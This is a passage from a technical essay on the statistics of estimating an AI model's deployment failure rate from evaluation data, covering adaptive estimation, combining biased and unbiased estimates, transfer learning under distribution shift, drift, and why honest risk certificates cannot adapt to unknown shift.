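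A stricter test, such as the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, would catch the 1.4 points, but it would also raise false alarms. Each false alarm sends the evaluator back to a narrow and very noisy window, and a few false alarms can dominate the mean squared error. For a related problem with two levels of smoothness, *Lepski's Method and Adaptive Estimation of Nonlinear Integral Functionals of Density* (2015) requires the probability of wrongly choosing the rougher level to be of order 1/n. Normally distributed noise exceeds √(2 log n) standard errors with about that probability.

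How much the method loses in a particular case depends on how steeply the bias changes around the ideal setting. Chetverikov explains that if the bias hardly changes there, many settings look equally good and the loss can exceed the oracle's error. If the bias changes steeply, the method finds the right setting easily and the loss may be much smaller.

The method also needs candidates that can be ordered so that bias rises and noise falls from one to the next. *Universal pointwise selection rule in multivariate function estimation* (2008) points out that this ordering is generally not possible when the data vary in several dimensions, and offers a different rule for that case. Test prompts vary in many ways, such as length, language and topic, so an evaluator can't simply rank them by their distance from real use.

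### Why no method can avoid the penalty

Brown and Low (1996), in *A Constrained Risk Inequality with Applications to Nonparametric Functional Estimation*, prove that an estimator that is extremely accurate in one possible world must be inaccurate in another that produces similar data. Lepski's method loses accuracy for this reason, not because it is a poor method. Duchi and Ruan (2020), in *A constrained risk inequality for general losses*, extend the result to other ways of scoring errors and give a proof of only a few lines.

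Call the worlds 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is θ₀ in world 0 and θ₁ in world 1, and Δ = |θ₁ − θ₀| is the distance between them. The evaluator sees data x, which have probability (or density) g₀(x) in world 0 and g₁(x) in world 1, and reports an estimate T(x). E₀ and E₁ denote averages over the data in the two worlds. Suppose T is very good in world 0, with a mean squared error of at most ε²:

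E₀[(T − θ₀)²] ≤ ε²

How similar the data are in the two worlds is measured by

I = E₀[(g₁/g₀)²]

This is 1 plus the chi-square divergence between the two distributions of the data. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

The estimate T cannot be close to both θ₀ and θ₁. Wherever it lies, its distances from the two add up to at least Δ. Averaging over the data in world 1 gives

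E₁|T − θ₁| ≥ Δ − E₁|T − θ₀|

The last term is an average in world 1, but the accuracy of T is known only in world 0. Weighting by the ratio g₁/g₀ converts one into the other, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the ratio from the error:

E₁|T − θ₀| = E₀[(g₁/g₀) · |T − θ₀|] ≤ √I · ε

A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so whenever ε√I is less than Δ,

E₁[(T − θ₁)²] ≥ (Δ − ε√I)²

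Brown and Low also give an example in which the two sides are equal, so nobody can improve the inequality in general.

The average of n normal measurements with standard error s has mean squared error s², whatever the true mean is. If the true means in the two worlds are 0 and Δ, then I = exp(Δ²/s²). An estimator with mean squared error s²/100 when the true mean is 0 must have mean squared error of at least 1.7s² when the true mean is 1.8s. If its mean squared error at 0 is a millionth of s², then its mean squared error at 3.4s is more than 9s².

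Lepski's logarithm follows from the same trade-off. In world 0, the curve is smooth. World 1 adds a bump at the point of interest that only the rougher class allows. An estimator that matches the oracle on smooth curves has an error ε² that is smaller than the rough-curve rate by some power of n, so I can be as large as a power of n before ε√I reaches Δ. With normal noise, log I is proportional to n times the squared height of the bump times its width. The bump can therefore grow until that product is about log n, whereas the product would have to stay near 1 if the estimator didn't have to match the oracle on smooth curves. For β = 1, a bump of height H needs a width of about H because its slope is bounded. Setting nH³ equal to log n gives H² = (log n/n)^(2/3), which is Lepski's rate.

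Duchi and Ruan use Hodges' estimator to show how badly an attempt to avoid the trade-off can turn out. The estimator equals the average of n measurements, unless that average is within n^(−1/4) of zero, when the estimator is set to zero. With a million measurements of unit variance, the cut-off is 0.032 and the standard error of the average is 0.001. The estimator is almost always exactly right if the true mean is zero, but if the true mean is 0.02, it is still almost always zero, which is wrong by 20 standard errors.

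### A precise estimate that may be biased

A developer with a large safety evaluation and a few deployment labels faces a simpler version of this problem. Suppose 300,000 test prompts give a failure rate of 1%, and the developer also has labels for 3,000 outputs sampled at random from a limited release. The test estimates deployment risk very precisely, but with an unknown bias, R_P − R_Q. The labels give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points.

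Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine a small randomised trial with a large database of patient records. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) works out what an oracle should do if it knows a cap on the bias in the records. It should ignore the records if the cap is above the trial's standard error, and pool the two sources as though there were no bias if the cap is below it. In the developer's case, the test results are worth using only if they lie within about 0.18 points of the truth.

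Chen and colleagues observe that, without a cap, estimating the bias by subtracting one estimate from the other and then correcting for it just returns the trial's own estimate, so the records contribute nothing. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) add that when the two sources are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the quantity of interest. They also explain that no combination can beat the unbiased estimate at every level of bias, so any combination that does better at small biases does worse at larger ones.

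Chen and colleagues' solution is soft thresholding. The statistician measures the difference between the two estimates in standard errors, subtracts a fixed threshold from its size, and treats what remains as the bias. If nothing remains, the estimated bias is zero. They prove that with a suitable threshold this matches the oracle up to logarithmic factors, without any knowledge of the bias. (For confidence intervals, they show that matching the oracle is generally impossible.)

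To compare such methods exactly, *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) uses a measure from the economists Armstrong, Kline and Sun, the adaptation regret. For a cap B on the size of the bias, it is

(worst mean squared error of the method when the bias is at most B) / (smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve for that B)

A method's cost of adaptation is the largest ratio, over all values of B, of its error to the error of an oracle that knows B. If this ratio is 1.44, the method's error is at most 44% above the oracle's, whatever the value of B.

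There are two estimates of how much an additional newspaper raised turnout in American presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. One needs few assumptions and gives 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. The other gives 0.24 points, with a standard error of 0.09, but may be biased if newspapers had different effects in different places. Its variance is 0.41 times that of the first. At that ratio, the best possible adaptive estimator has a mean squared error at most 44% above the oracle's. The maximum excess is 46% for soft thresholding with a threshold of 0.64 standard errors, and 145% for always using the noisier estimate. For always using the more precise estimate, the excess has no upper limit.

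Many researchers would instead test for bias first, using the precise estimate if the two estimates do not differ significantly and the unbiased one if they do. At the usual 5% level, this procedure has an error up to 134% above the oracle's, nearly as bad as never using the precise estimate.

### Why testing for bias first does badly

The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of the unbiased estimate, for normal errors and a variance ratio of 0.41. Bias is in units of the standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

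| Bias | Chance that the test finds no bias | Always use the precise estimate | Test first | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 83% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 48% | 2.77 | 1.85 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 15% | 5.72 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2% | 9.85 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

Testing first works well when there is no bias or when the bias is so large that the test nearly always detects it, but it works poorly in between. At a bias of two standard errors, the test misses the bias about half the time, and the researcher then accepts all of it. The oracle's error at that point is about 0.79, compared with 1.85 for testing first. Worse, the test passes in just those samples where noise has pushed the unbiased estimate towards the biased one, so both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

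Part of the problem is the conventional 5% level, which leaves a lot of bias uncorrected. Lowering the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.43 standard errors, the best value for this ratio, reduces the maximum excess from 134% to 82%. The rest comes from the jump at the cut-off, where a tiny change in the data switches the answer from one estimate to the other. In the newspaper example, the estimates differ by 1.75 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level, so the researcher reports the precise estimate, 0.24. Soft thresholding, which has no jump, subtracts 0.64 from 1.75 and treats the remaining 1.11 as bias. The estimate becomes 0.36, which is 63% of the way from the precise estimate to the unbiased one.

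Oberst and colleagues recommend plotting curves like those in the table and reading off the bias threshold, the largest bias at which a method still beats using the unbiased estimate alone. Here the threshold is about 1.5 standard errors for soft thresholding and about 0.85 for testing first.

A developer might first test a benchmark for bias by comparing it with a small sample of real use, then publish the benchmark figure if the test finds "no significant difference". With 3,000 labels, that test would miss a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.4% about half the time.

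Soft thresholding also has limits when one estimate is far more precise than the other. With 300,000 test prompts and 3,000 labels, the variance ratio is about 0.01. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the mean squared error can then be four to five times the oracle's, and if the bias is large, it is more than three times that of the labels alone. The developer can avoid such a large increase over the labels alone by setting a limit in advance, for example by considering only methods whose error is always at most 1.5 times that of the labels alone. These methods still reduce the error considerably when the bias is small.

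## When can evaluation data be used as well as if their distance from deployment were known?

The developer with 300,000 test prompts and 3,000 deployment labels could get within a factor of four to five of an oracle's squared error without knowing a cap on the bias. Results from transfer learning, the study of how to use data from one distribution to learn about another, are encouraging for a developer with one source of evaluation data and one fixed kind of model. But a developer who must also choose between kinds of model, or between several evaluation suites, can do far worse than the oracle.

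Most of this research concerns training classifiers, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. The developer trains the filter on requests that judges labelled for the evaluation, and wants it to make few mistakes in deployment.

### The transfer exponent

Suppose the filter gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. In deployment, the scores of harmful requests are spread evenly between the correct threshold and the maximum. The evaluators wrote mostly blatant requests, so few of them score near the correct threshold, and the density of their scores is proportional to the square of the distance above it. If the developer sets the threshold a tenth of the way from the correct value to the maximum, the filter misses 10% of harmful requests in deployment but only 0.1% in the evaluation.

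Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe this relationship with a single number, the transfer exponent ρ. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the best classifier in the class under consideration. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which, with some constant C,

(excess error under Q)^ρ ≤ C · (excess error under P)

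for every classifier in the class. In the example ρ is 3, because 0.1³ = 0.001. If ρ and C were both 1, an excess error of 0.1% in the evaluation would mean at most 0.1% in deployment.

The exponent describes transfer in one direction only. A filter that misses 10% of harmful requests in deployment misses just 0.1% in the evaluation, so transfer from deployment data to evaluation data is easy but the reverse is hard. Total variation distance cannot capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

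*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) gives an earlier version of the exponent. This version measures how quickly the evaluation probability of a small neighbourhood around a typical deployment input shrinks, relative to its deployment probability, as the neighbourhood gets smaller. The exponent is 0 if the density ratio has a cap, and infinite if some deployment inputs are far from anything in the evaluation. When evaluation inputs vary in ten ways and deployment inputs in only seven of those, the exponent is 3, so a broad evaluation can still be informative about a narrower use. With the roles reversed, the exponent is infinite, and the evaluation provides little information about deployment.

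Bounds like Ben-David's add a divergence term to the evaluation risk, and collecting more evaluation data does not remove it. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that such bounds can be much too pessimistic. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 in the evaluation and from 0 to 1 in deployment, and the correct threshold is 0.5. The divergence term is then at least a quarter. But any wrong threshold between 0 and 1 misclassifies exactly twice as large a share of deployment inputs as of evaluation inputs, so ρ is 1, and the excess error in deployment falls to zero as the evaluation sample grows.

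The exponent can be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. This happens when evaluation inputs cluster around the correct threshold, so each one helps locate the threshold more than a random deployment input would. Adversarial test sets, which evaluators fill with borderline cases, may therefore be better than ordinary traffic for training a filter, even though the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

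### One class of models

Let n_P be the number of labelled evaluation examples, n_Q the number of deployment labels and d the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its complexity that for simple classes is roughly the number of adjustable parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest excess error in deployment that any method can promise is

min{ (d/n_P)^(1/2ρ) + bias, (d/n_Q)^(1/2) }

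The bias is the excess deployment error of the classifier that is best under P, and it would remain even with unlimited evaluation data. The table shows the case with no bias, d = 10, a million evaluation examples and 1,000 deployment labels. The deployment labels alone give an excess error of 10%.

| ρ | Excess error from evaluation data alone | Deployment labels that would do as well | Best rate from both |
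|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 3,200 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 460 | 10% |

At ρ = 3, the million evaluation examples are less useful than the thousand labels. To reach an excess error of 1%, the developer would need 100,000 deployment labels or ten trillion evaluation examples.

Because the rate is a minimum of two terms, an oracle loses at most a constant factor by throwing away the less useful data set. The developer does not know ρ and so does not know which one that is, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that reaches the same rate, up to logarithms:

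1. Train one classifier on the evaluation data and another on the deployment labels.
2. Compare their error rates on the deployment labels.
3. Keep the first classifier unless it does worse than the second by more than noise can explain.

If the first classifier passes, its error is at most slightly higher than the second's, so it achieves the rate from the labels. If it is the better of the two, it will almost certainly pass, and the developer also gets the rate from the evaluation data. The more obvious method is to keep whichever classifier scores better on held-out labels. With 1,000 labels, noise in that comparison can add about 3 percentage points of error, ten times the 0.3% achievable at ρ = 1.

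In *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) prove that the rate is the best possible with or without bias. Adaptation also succeeds for several kinds of more flexible models. For one form of conditional shift, *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) gives a classifier that matches the oracle up to a logarithmic factor, and *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) does the same for regression. The method in *Adaptive transfer learning* (2021) takes only the two data sets as input and achieves the best rate up to a power of a logarithm.

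Methods of this kind can also determine how many deployment labels to request. Kpotufe and Martinet's procedure starts with labelled evaluation data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and requests labels only for deployment inputs with too few labelled neighbours. If the evaluation data already cover deployment well enough, it requests none. The unlabelled inputs help choose which labels to request, but they do not improve the best achievable rate. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that this rate would be the same even for a learner who knew both input distributions exactly.

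### Choosing between model classes

Developers rarely settle on one class of models in advance. They try networks of different sizes, and each size has its own transfer exponent and bias. Hanneke and colleagues show that widening even a simple two-layer network can reduce the bias while making the exponent worse. So a small network may do better in deployment than a large one that fits the evaluation data more closely.

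An oracle that knows which class transfers best can use that class. Hanneke and colleagues give a method that, without this knowledge, achieves the rate of the smallest class that contains the best classifier for the evaluation data, or the rate from deployment labels alone if that is lower. They prove that in general no method without this knowledge can do better. The gap between this rate and the oracle's can be arbitrarily large.

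The proof uses only four filters. A small class contains two filters that disagree only on inputs in a region A. A larger class adds two more, which disagree with each other only on a region B. Each region has probability 1/(32·n_P) in the evaluation, where n_P is the number of evaluation examples, so the evaluation data will probably contain no example from either. In deployment, one region is much more common than the other, but still rare enough for the deployment labels to miss it. With a million evaluation examples and 100 deployment labels, the regions' deployment probabilities could be one in 5,700 and one in 32 million.

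There are four possible worlds, depending on which region is more common and whether requests in the two regions are harmful. With a probability of at least 7/8, the data look the same in all four. The best filters in the two classes are equally good in deployment, so the oracle uses the class whose filters disagree only on the rarer region, where picking the wrong filter causes one error in 32 million requests. A learner without the oracle's knowledge can't tell which class that is. For any learning method, including one that returns a filter outside both classes, there is a world in which, with a probability of at least 1/8, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of the more common region's probability.

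The loss is small in absolute terms in this example because 100 deployment labels would probably reveal a hidden region much larger than 1/5,700 of deployment traffic. Without labels, the hidden region could make up nearly half of that traffic.

### Several evaluation suites

A developer who only wants to estimate a failure rate doesn't need to train a classifier or choose a model class. But the developer may have more than one evaluation suite, and the suites may give different estimates.

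Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, consider a statistician who estimates d numbers from n₀ observations of the target and n observations from each of m sources. The oracle knows a cap on the bias of every source. Its best strategy, up to a constant, is to pool the target data with the set S of sources that minimises

d·τ²/N_S + h_S²

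where τ² is the noise variance of one observation, N_S is the number of observations in the pool and h_S is the largest bias cap among the pooled sources. As before, a method's cost of adaptation is its worst ratio to the oracle, now over all combinations of caps, and the intrinsic cost is the lowest that any method can achieve.

With one source, the intrinsic cost is at most logarithmic, in line with the earlier result for soft thresholding. With a fixed number of sources, two or more, it is of order

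max( n/(d·n₀), 1 )

For a single failure rate, d is 1. If the developer has two evaluation suites of 50,000 prompts each and 500 deployment labels, not knowing the suites' distance from deployment increases the squared error by a factor on the order of 100.

Suppose the first suite gives a failure rate of 9% and the second 11%, each with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, and one of them matches deployment exactly. The labels contain 50 failures, a rate of 10% with a standard error of 1.3 points, so they fit both suites equally well. An oracle that knows which suite is right has a typical error of 0.13 points. A developer who reports the midpoint, 10%, is off by a full point whichever suite is right, and the squared error is about 56 times the oracle's.

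Using the labels more carefully can't remove the problem. If errors are normally distributed, the hardest case is when the suites differ by about two and a half of the labels' standard errors. No estimator can then guarantee a mean squared error below about 48 times the oracle's, whereas with a single suite of the same size the factor was only four to five. Ignoring both suites and using only the labels gives a mean squared error about 200 times the oracle's when both suites happen to be right, since the oracle can then pool 100,500 observations.

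The oracle's knowledge helps it more with two suites than with one. With one suite, a bias too small for the labels to detect may still be about as large as the labels' own error. An oracle that knows only that the bias is within this limit has little use for the suite either, so the developer loses little by comparison. With two suites, the oracle knows which one to trust and gets nearly the full benefit of 50,000 prompts, while the developer has to find this out from 500 labels.

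Estimating more numbers at once reduces the relative penalty for not knowing the distance. If judges mark every output for 100 separate kinds of harm, d is 100 and n/(d·n₀) is 1, so the penalty is only a constant factor. The oracle's total squared error is 100 times as large because it has 100 rates to estimate, while telling the two suites apart is no harder than before. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) finds a similar pattern when a learner chooses among T tasks. Not knowing which tasks are close to the target adds an error proportional to log T, while learning from the target data alone gives an error proportional to d, the number of parameters. The relative penalty is therefore largest when there is only one parameter to learn and shrinks as d grows.

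Adding more suites increases the penalty for not knowing their distances from deployment. With ten suites of 50,000 prompts each, the penalty rises to the order of 1,000 for a single failure rate. The developer can still fall back on the labels and do no worse than before, but an oracle that knows the distances may now have half a million useful prompts.

*Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* found that adaptation works with several sources, up to a logarithmic factor. Chakraborty and Maity conclude that this result depended on its particular setting, so it does not show that adaptation always works when the number of sources is fixed. Without deployment labels, the difficulty is clear in any setting. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* points out that no algorithm can decide which of two equally large sources to use if one is identical to the target and the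 learner has no target data.

### Knowledge that reduces the cost

The cost falls if the developer knows something about how the suites relate to deployment. Chakraborty and Maity examine three kinds of knowledge.

The most useful thing to know is the order of the sources from least to most biased. The developer then only has to consider the first source, the first two, and so on, rather than every possible subset. The method computes a confidence region for each of these pools, starting with the deployment labels alone, and keeps adding sources while all the regions so far share a point. Like Lepski's method, it stops when an estimate moves by more than noise can explain. For any number of sources, it performs as well as an oracle that knows their distances from deployment, up to a logarithmic factor.

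In the example, suppose the developer knows that the first suite is at least as close to deployment as the second. Using ordinary 95% intervals for simplicity (the actual method uses wider ones), the labels alone give 10.0% ± 2.6, the labels with the first suite give 9.0% ± 0.3, and all the data give 10.0% ± 0.2. The last two intervals do not overlap, so the developer leaves out the second suite and reports 9.0%. If the ordering was wrong and the second suite was the accurate one, this figure is 2 points too low, and the developer could not detect the error from the calculation.

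For two sources, Chakraborty and Maity describe a method that uses the source believed to be closer unless the target data clearly favour the other. With this method, a wrong ordering does little harm if the worse source is so biased that the target data reveal it, or if both biases are smaller than the noise in the sources. Between these extremes it can do great harm, and the two suites at 9% and 11% are in that range.

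Clustering is a second kind of structure. If the sources fall into two groups and all members of a group have the same true values, the statistician can pool the data within each group and choose between the two. With equal sample sizes and groups of similar size, this matches the oracle up to a logarithmic factor for up to order d sources. A general method that tries every subset achieves this for only about √d sources. Neither method helps much with a single failure rate, because two suites that disagree are already two clusters, and the developer still has to choose between them.

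The third possibility is that every bad source is far enough from the target to be detected from the data. The statistician can then discard each source whose estimate is too far from the target's and pool the rest, which increases the error by only a constant factor. In the example, a bad suite would have to be wrong by at least three times the labels' standard error, or about 4 points. This assumption excludes the dangerous suites, which are wrong by less than that, but doesn't solve the problem they pose.

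In simulations with 100 parameters, the clustering and discarding methods did about as well as the oracle when the bad sources were very close to the target or very far from it. At intermediate distances, the discarding method had up to 64 times the squared error of the clustering method when the sources formed two clusters. When they did not, the clustering method had at most 8 times the squared error of the discarding method.

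### Data ordered by age

Evaluation suites rarely have a reliable ranking, but deployment records have dates. If usage changes gradually, last week's outputs are probably closer to today's than last year's are. The developer then has to choose how far back to go, which involves the same trade-off between noise and bias as choosing a window of conversation lengths.

Suppose a developer is tracking a failure rate and knows that the rate changes by at most Δ from one output to the next. An average over the latest r outputs has an error of about 1/√r from noise and at most rΔ from drift. If Δ is one in a million, the best window r is 10,000 outputs, and each term is one percentage point. Older methods fix the window this way before looking at the data. If the failure rate has in fact been constant for a million outputs, they still use only the latest 10,000, so their error is ten times as large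 as it would be if they averaged all million.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, remove the need to know Δ. Their method starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the window until the averages over the current and doubled windows differ by more than a multiple of the expected noise. It then returns the current window. The method never estimates the drift, which is often impossible to do with only one observation from each moment.

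With high probability, the error is within a constant factor of the best bound of this form for any window, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the window's length. For a million outputs, that term is about 3. The constant in the proof is as large as 21, so the result is more informative about how the error scales than about its size in a particular case. For binary classification, Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no method can improve on the rate by more than constant factors and this small term. Training a classifier takes more work than tracking one rate, because the method has to find the classifier whose error rate differs most between the newer and older halves of the doubled window. For many classes of classifiers, finding it exactly is computationally hard.

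The closest work to safety evaluation is by Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They use an adaptive window to estimate a trained model's current error rate. They also estimate the difference between two models' error rates directly, and choose among many models by running a knockout tournament of these comparisons. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) calculates the noise from the data instead of assuming the worst case, which can give a tighter bound. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the window with wavelet denoising, which separates signal from noise at several time scales, and still achieves the optimal error rate.

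All of these methods need some data from after any sudden change, and before a new release there are no such data. If the release raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points overnight, an average over fewer than about 100 new outputs is too noisy to show the increase reliably. Until there are enough new outputs, the method may keep averaging over outputs from the old release.

Results on drift and transfer bound the error of an estimate or a trained classifier, but they do not give the developer a safety certificate. Mazzetto and Upfal's bound depends on how much the distribution changed within the window, and Hanneke and Kpotufe's rate depends on ρ and the bias. The developer can run both methods without knowing these quantities but cannot calculate the bounds.

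## Why can an estimate adapt to an unknown shift when a safety certificate cannot?

Statisticians studying how to estimate a curve at one point were the first to work out why estimates can adapt but guarantees often cannot. A shorter version of their argument applies to deployment risk.

### Confidence intervals for a curve

The evaluator with a million test conversations wanted the failure rate at exactly 10,000 words. If the rate changes smoothly with length (β = 1), an oracle that is given β has a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Lepski's method, which does not require β, has a typical error about 2.4 times as large. That factor stays the same even if the method must also work for curves as rough as β = 0.1.

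Now suppose the evaluator wants a 95% confidence interval that is honest for all these curves. In 1997 the statistician Mark Low gave examples in which such an interval has to be long even when the true curve is smooth. Cai and Low (2004), in *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, give the general theory. In this example, the length of the interval is of order n^(−β/(2β+1)), where β is the roughest value that the evaluator allows for. With β = 0.1 and a million conversations, that is about 32 percentage points, whether or not the true curve is smooth. An oracle who knows that β = 1 needs about 1 point. (These figures again leave out constants.)

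The interval is so long because a curve with β = 0.1 can have a spike at 10,000 words that is 32 points high but so narrow that only about ten of the million conversations fall inside it. Ten conversations are too few to show reliably whether the spike is there, so an honest interval has to contain the heights of both the smooth curve and the spike.

Lepski's method would probably miss the spike and be wrong by about 32 points. But an oracle who knew only that β = 0.1 would typically be wrong by a similar amount, so the method still compares well with the oracle. On a smooth curve, both are accurate. The method can therefore do well relative to the oracle in both cases without the evaluator learning which case applies, but the evaluator would have to learn this to publish a short interval.

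Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, explains the difficulty using hypothesis tests. An honest interval that was short for smooth curves could contain the smooth height or the spike's height, but not both. Checking which one it contained would be a reliable test for the spike, and no such test exists. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, quote Robins and van der Vaart's remark that an adaptive estimator "does not reveal which model it adapts to".

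Cai and Low give a formula for this. They consider pairs of curves, one smooth and one from the full class, that can barely be told apart using the data, and find the pair whose heights at the chosen point differ most. The expected length of a 95% interval on smooth curves is at least 0.45 times that difference. When each class of curves contains the smoother ones, they also construct an interval that comes within a constant factor of this limit for every class at once, although the factor in the proof is about 42. Cai reports that putting an interval around an adaptive estimate, which he describes as common practice, generally gives worse intervals.

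Not knowing which class the curve belongs to can widen the interval even more when neither class contains the other. Suppose the curve is smooth on one side of 10,000 words and has β = 0.1 on the other. An evaluator who knows which side is smooth can use the data from that side and get an interval of about 1 point. An evaluator who doesn't know needs an interval of about 32 points, although knowing would reduce it to about 1 point whichever side is smooth. The developer with two disagreeing evaluation suites was in much the same position.

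### When confidence sets can adapt

Some restrictions on the curve remove the problem. If the evaluator knows that the failure rate never falls as conversations get longer, the curve cannot have a spike at 10,000 words. A rate that jumped by 32 points there would have to stay high for all longer conversations, and the evaluator has plenty of those in which to see it. Apart from noise, the average failure rate over slightly shorter conversations is a lower limit on the rate at 10,000 words, and the average over slightly longer ones is an upper limit. If the curve is smooth, the two limits are close together. Cai and Low show that intervals can adapt fully under some such shape restrictions.

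For deployment risk, the closest equivalent is knowing the direction of the shift. A developer who knows that the test prompts are at least as hard as real ones can use the evaluation bound as a certificate, without knowing how much harder they are. But the evaluation results alone can't establish that the test prompts are at least as hard.

Some confidence sets for the whole curve can also adapt. A confidence ball contains every curve whose squared distance from the estimate, averaged over the whole range, is below some limit. The evaluator can fit a curve to half of the data and use the other half to estimate its distance from the true curve. This estimate is quite accurate because the distance is an average over the whole range. *A sharp adaptive confidence ball for self-similar functions* (Nickl and Szabó, 2014) reports that such balls can adapt if the smoothest curves under consideration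 are less than twice as smooth as the roughest. If smoothness can vary more than this, the estimate of the distance is too noisy to justify the small ball that would be appropriate for a very smooth curve.

This exception is of little use for a certificate. Deployment risk is a single number, so there is no range to average over. More importantly, the second half of the data comes from the same curve as the quantity of interest, but a developer with only evaluation results has no second sample from deployment.

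The best-known way to make adaptation possible is to assume that the curve is self-similar, meaning it is about as rough in its fine detail as in its broad outline. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) studies confidence bands, which have to contain the entire curve, under this assumption. To know how wrong an estimate could be, the evaluator needs to know how rough the curve is at scales too small to observe. Self-similarity lets the evaluator infer this from the curve's roughness at larger scales.

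Bull calls a curve self-similar if its fluctuations keep reaching at least a fraction ε of the largest size that its smoothness class allows. They can be smaller at some scales, but not over too long a range of scales. A curve that looks smooth in outline but has one hidden spike fails this condition, and Bull calls such curves "deceptive". He proves that the condition is sufficient for adaptive bands, and that the bands become impossible again if it is relaxed even slightly to let the large fluctuations occur less often.

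Excluding deceptive curves makes it possible to know how accurate an estimate is, but it doesn't make estimation any easier. Bull finds that the best achievable rate for self-similar curves is the same as for the whole smoothness class, and Nickl and Szabó find the same for confidence balls.

### Two worlds with the same evaluation results

For deployment risk, the argument needs no smoothness and only a few lines of algebra. Consider two possible worlds:

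- In world A, the risk is b in the evaluation and b in deployment.
- In world B, the risk is b in the evaluation and b + δ in deployment.

The developer computes a certificate U from all the available data, which may include deployment labels. Honesty requires it to hold in world B:

Pr_B(U ≥ b + δ) ≥ 1 − α

Whether U is at least b + δ depends only on the data, so the probability of this differs between the worlds by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data. Therefore

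Pr_A(U ≥ b + δ) ≥ 1 − α − TV(data in A, data in B)

The left-hand side is about world A, where nothing has changed between evaluation and deployment. Even there, the probability that the developer publishes a figure that is too high by δ or more must be at least the right-hand side.

Without deployment labels, the developer has only evaluation results, which have the same distribution in both worlds, so the total variation distance between the two worlds' data is zero. For every δ that the shift cap permits, a 95% certificate in world A therefore has to be at least b + δ at least 95% of the time. If the evaluation risk is 0.1% and the developer can rule out only shifts of more than 0.02 in total variation, the certificate has to be about 2.1%, even if deployment matches the evaluation exactly. If the developer cannot rule out any shift, it has to be 100%.

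An estimate, unlike a certificate, can adapt to a shift cap the developer doesn't know. Suppose the evaluation is so large that the developer knows R_P almost exactly, and uses its value b as the estimate of R_Q. If the shift cap is c, this estimate is wrong by at most c. An oracle who knows c knows only that the deployment risk is between b − c and b + c, so its best guess is the midpoint b, and its worst error is also c. (If b is smaller than c, the range stops at zero and the oracle can guess somewhat higher, but its worst error is still at least half of c.) The developer's worst error is therefore at most twice the oracle's for every cap.

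For a certificate in the same situation, the factor has no limit. An oracle who knows there is no shift can publish 0.1%, while a developer with no cap has to publish 100%, which is 1,000 times as high.

### Clean results in evaluation and deployment

Deployment labels help because their distribution differs between the two worlds. Suppose a developer has 300 deployment labels and no shift cap, and found no failures in the evaluation or among the labels. How low can a 95% certificate be?

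Suppose the model never fails in world A and fails only in deployment, at rate δ, in world B. The evaluation shows no failures in either world, however many prompts it contains. The 300 deployment labels never show a failure in world A, and they show none in world B with probability (1 − δ)^300.

Whatever method the developer uses, it assigns some figure u to clean results. If δ is greater than u, the certificate is wrong in world B every time the labels are clean. An honest developer can allow this at most 5% of the time, so

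(1 − δ)^300 ≤ 0.05 for every δ greater than u

The smallest u that satisfies this is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. This is the zero-failure bound for the 300 labels alone, and even a billion clean evaluation prompts do not lower it.

The result depends on the shift having no cap. A cap on the density ratio, for example, would rule out this version of world B, because an outcome that never occurs in the evaluation could not occur in deployment either. With such a cap, more clean evaluation prompts do lower the certificate, as in the earlier calculation with B = 20.

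The conclusion is the same when failures occur. Suppose the evaluation has established a failure rate of 2%, and the developer has 400 deployment labels. The failure rate among those labels has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the errors are normal, the total variation distance between the labels from a deployment risk of 2% and those from 2.7% is 0.38. An honest 95% certificate has to be 2.7% or higher with a probability of at least 0.95 when the risk is 2.7%. So when there is no shift and the risk is 2%, it still has to be 2.7% or higher with a probability of at least 0.95 − 0.38, or 57%.

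Total variation is convenient, but it understates the problem. Publishing a figure below 2.7% means declaring that the deployment risk is not 2.7%. If the risk is in fact 2.7%, the developer may do this at most 5% of the time. The best possible test with that error rate compares the failure rate among the labels with a cut-off. When there is no shift, this test rules out 2.7% only 26% of the time, so the certificate must be 2.7% or higher at least 74% of the time.

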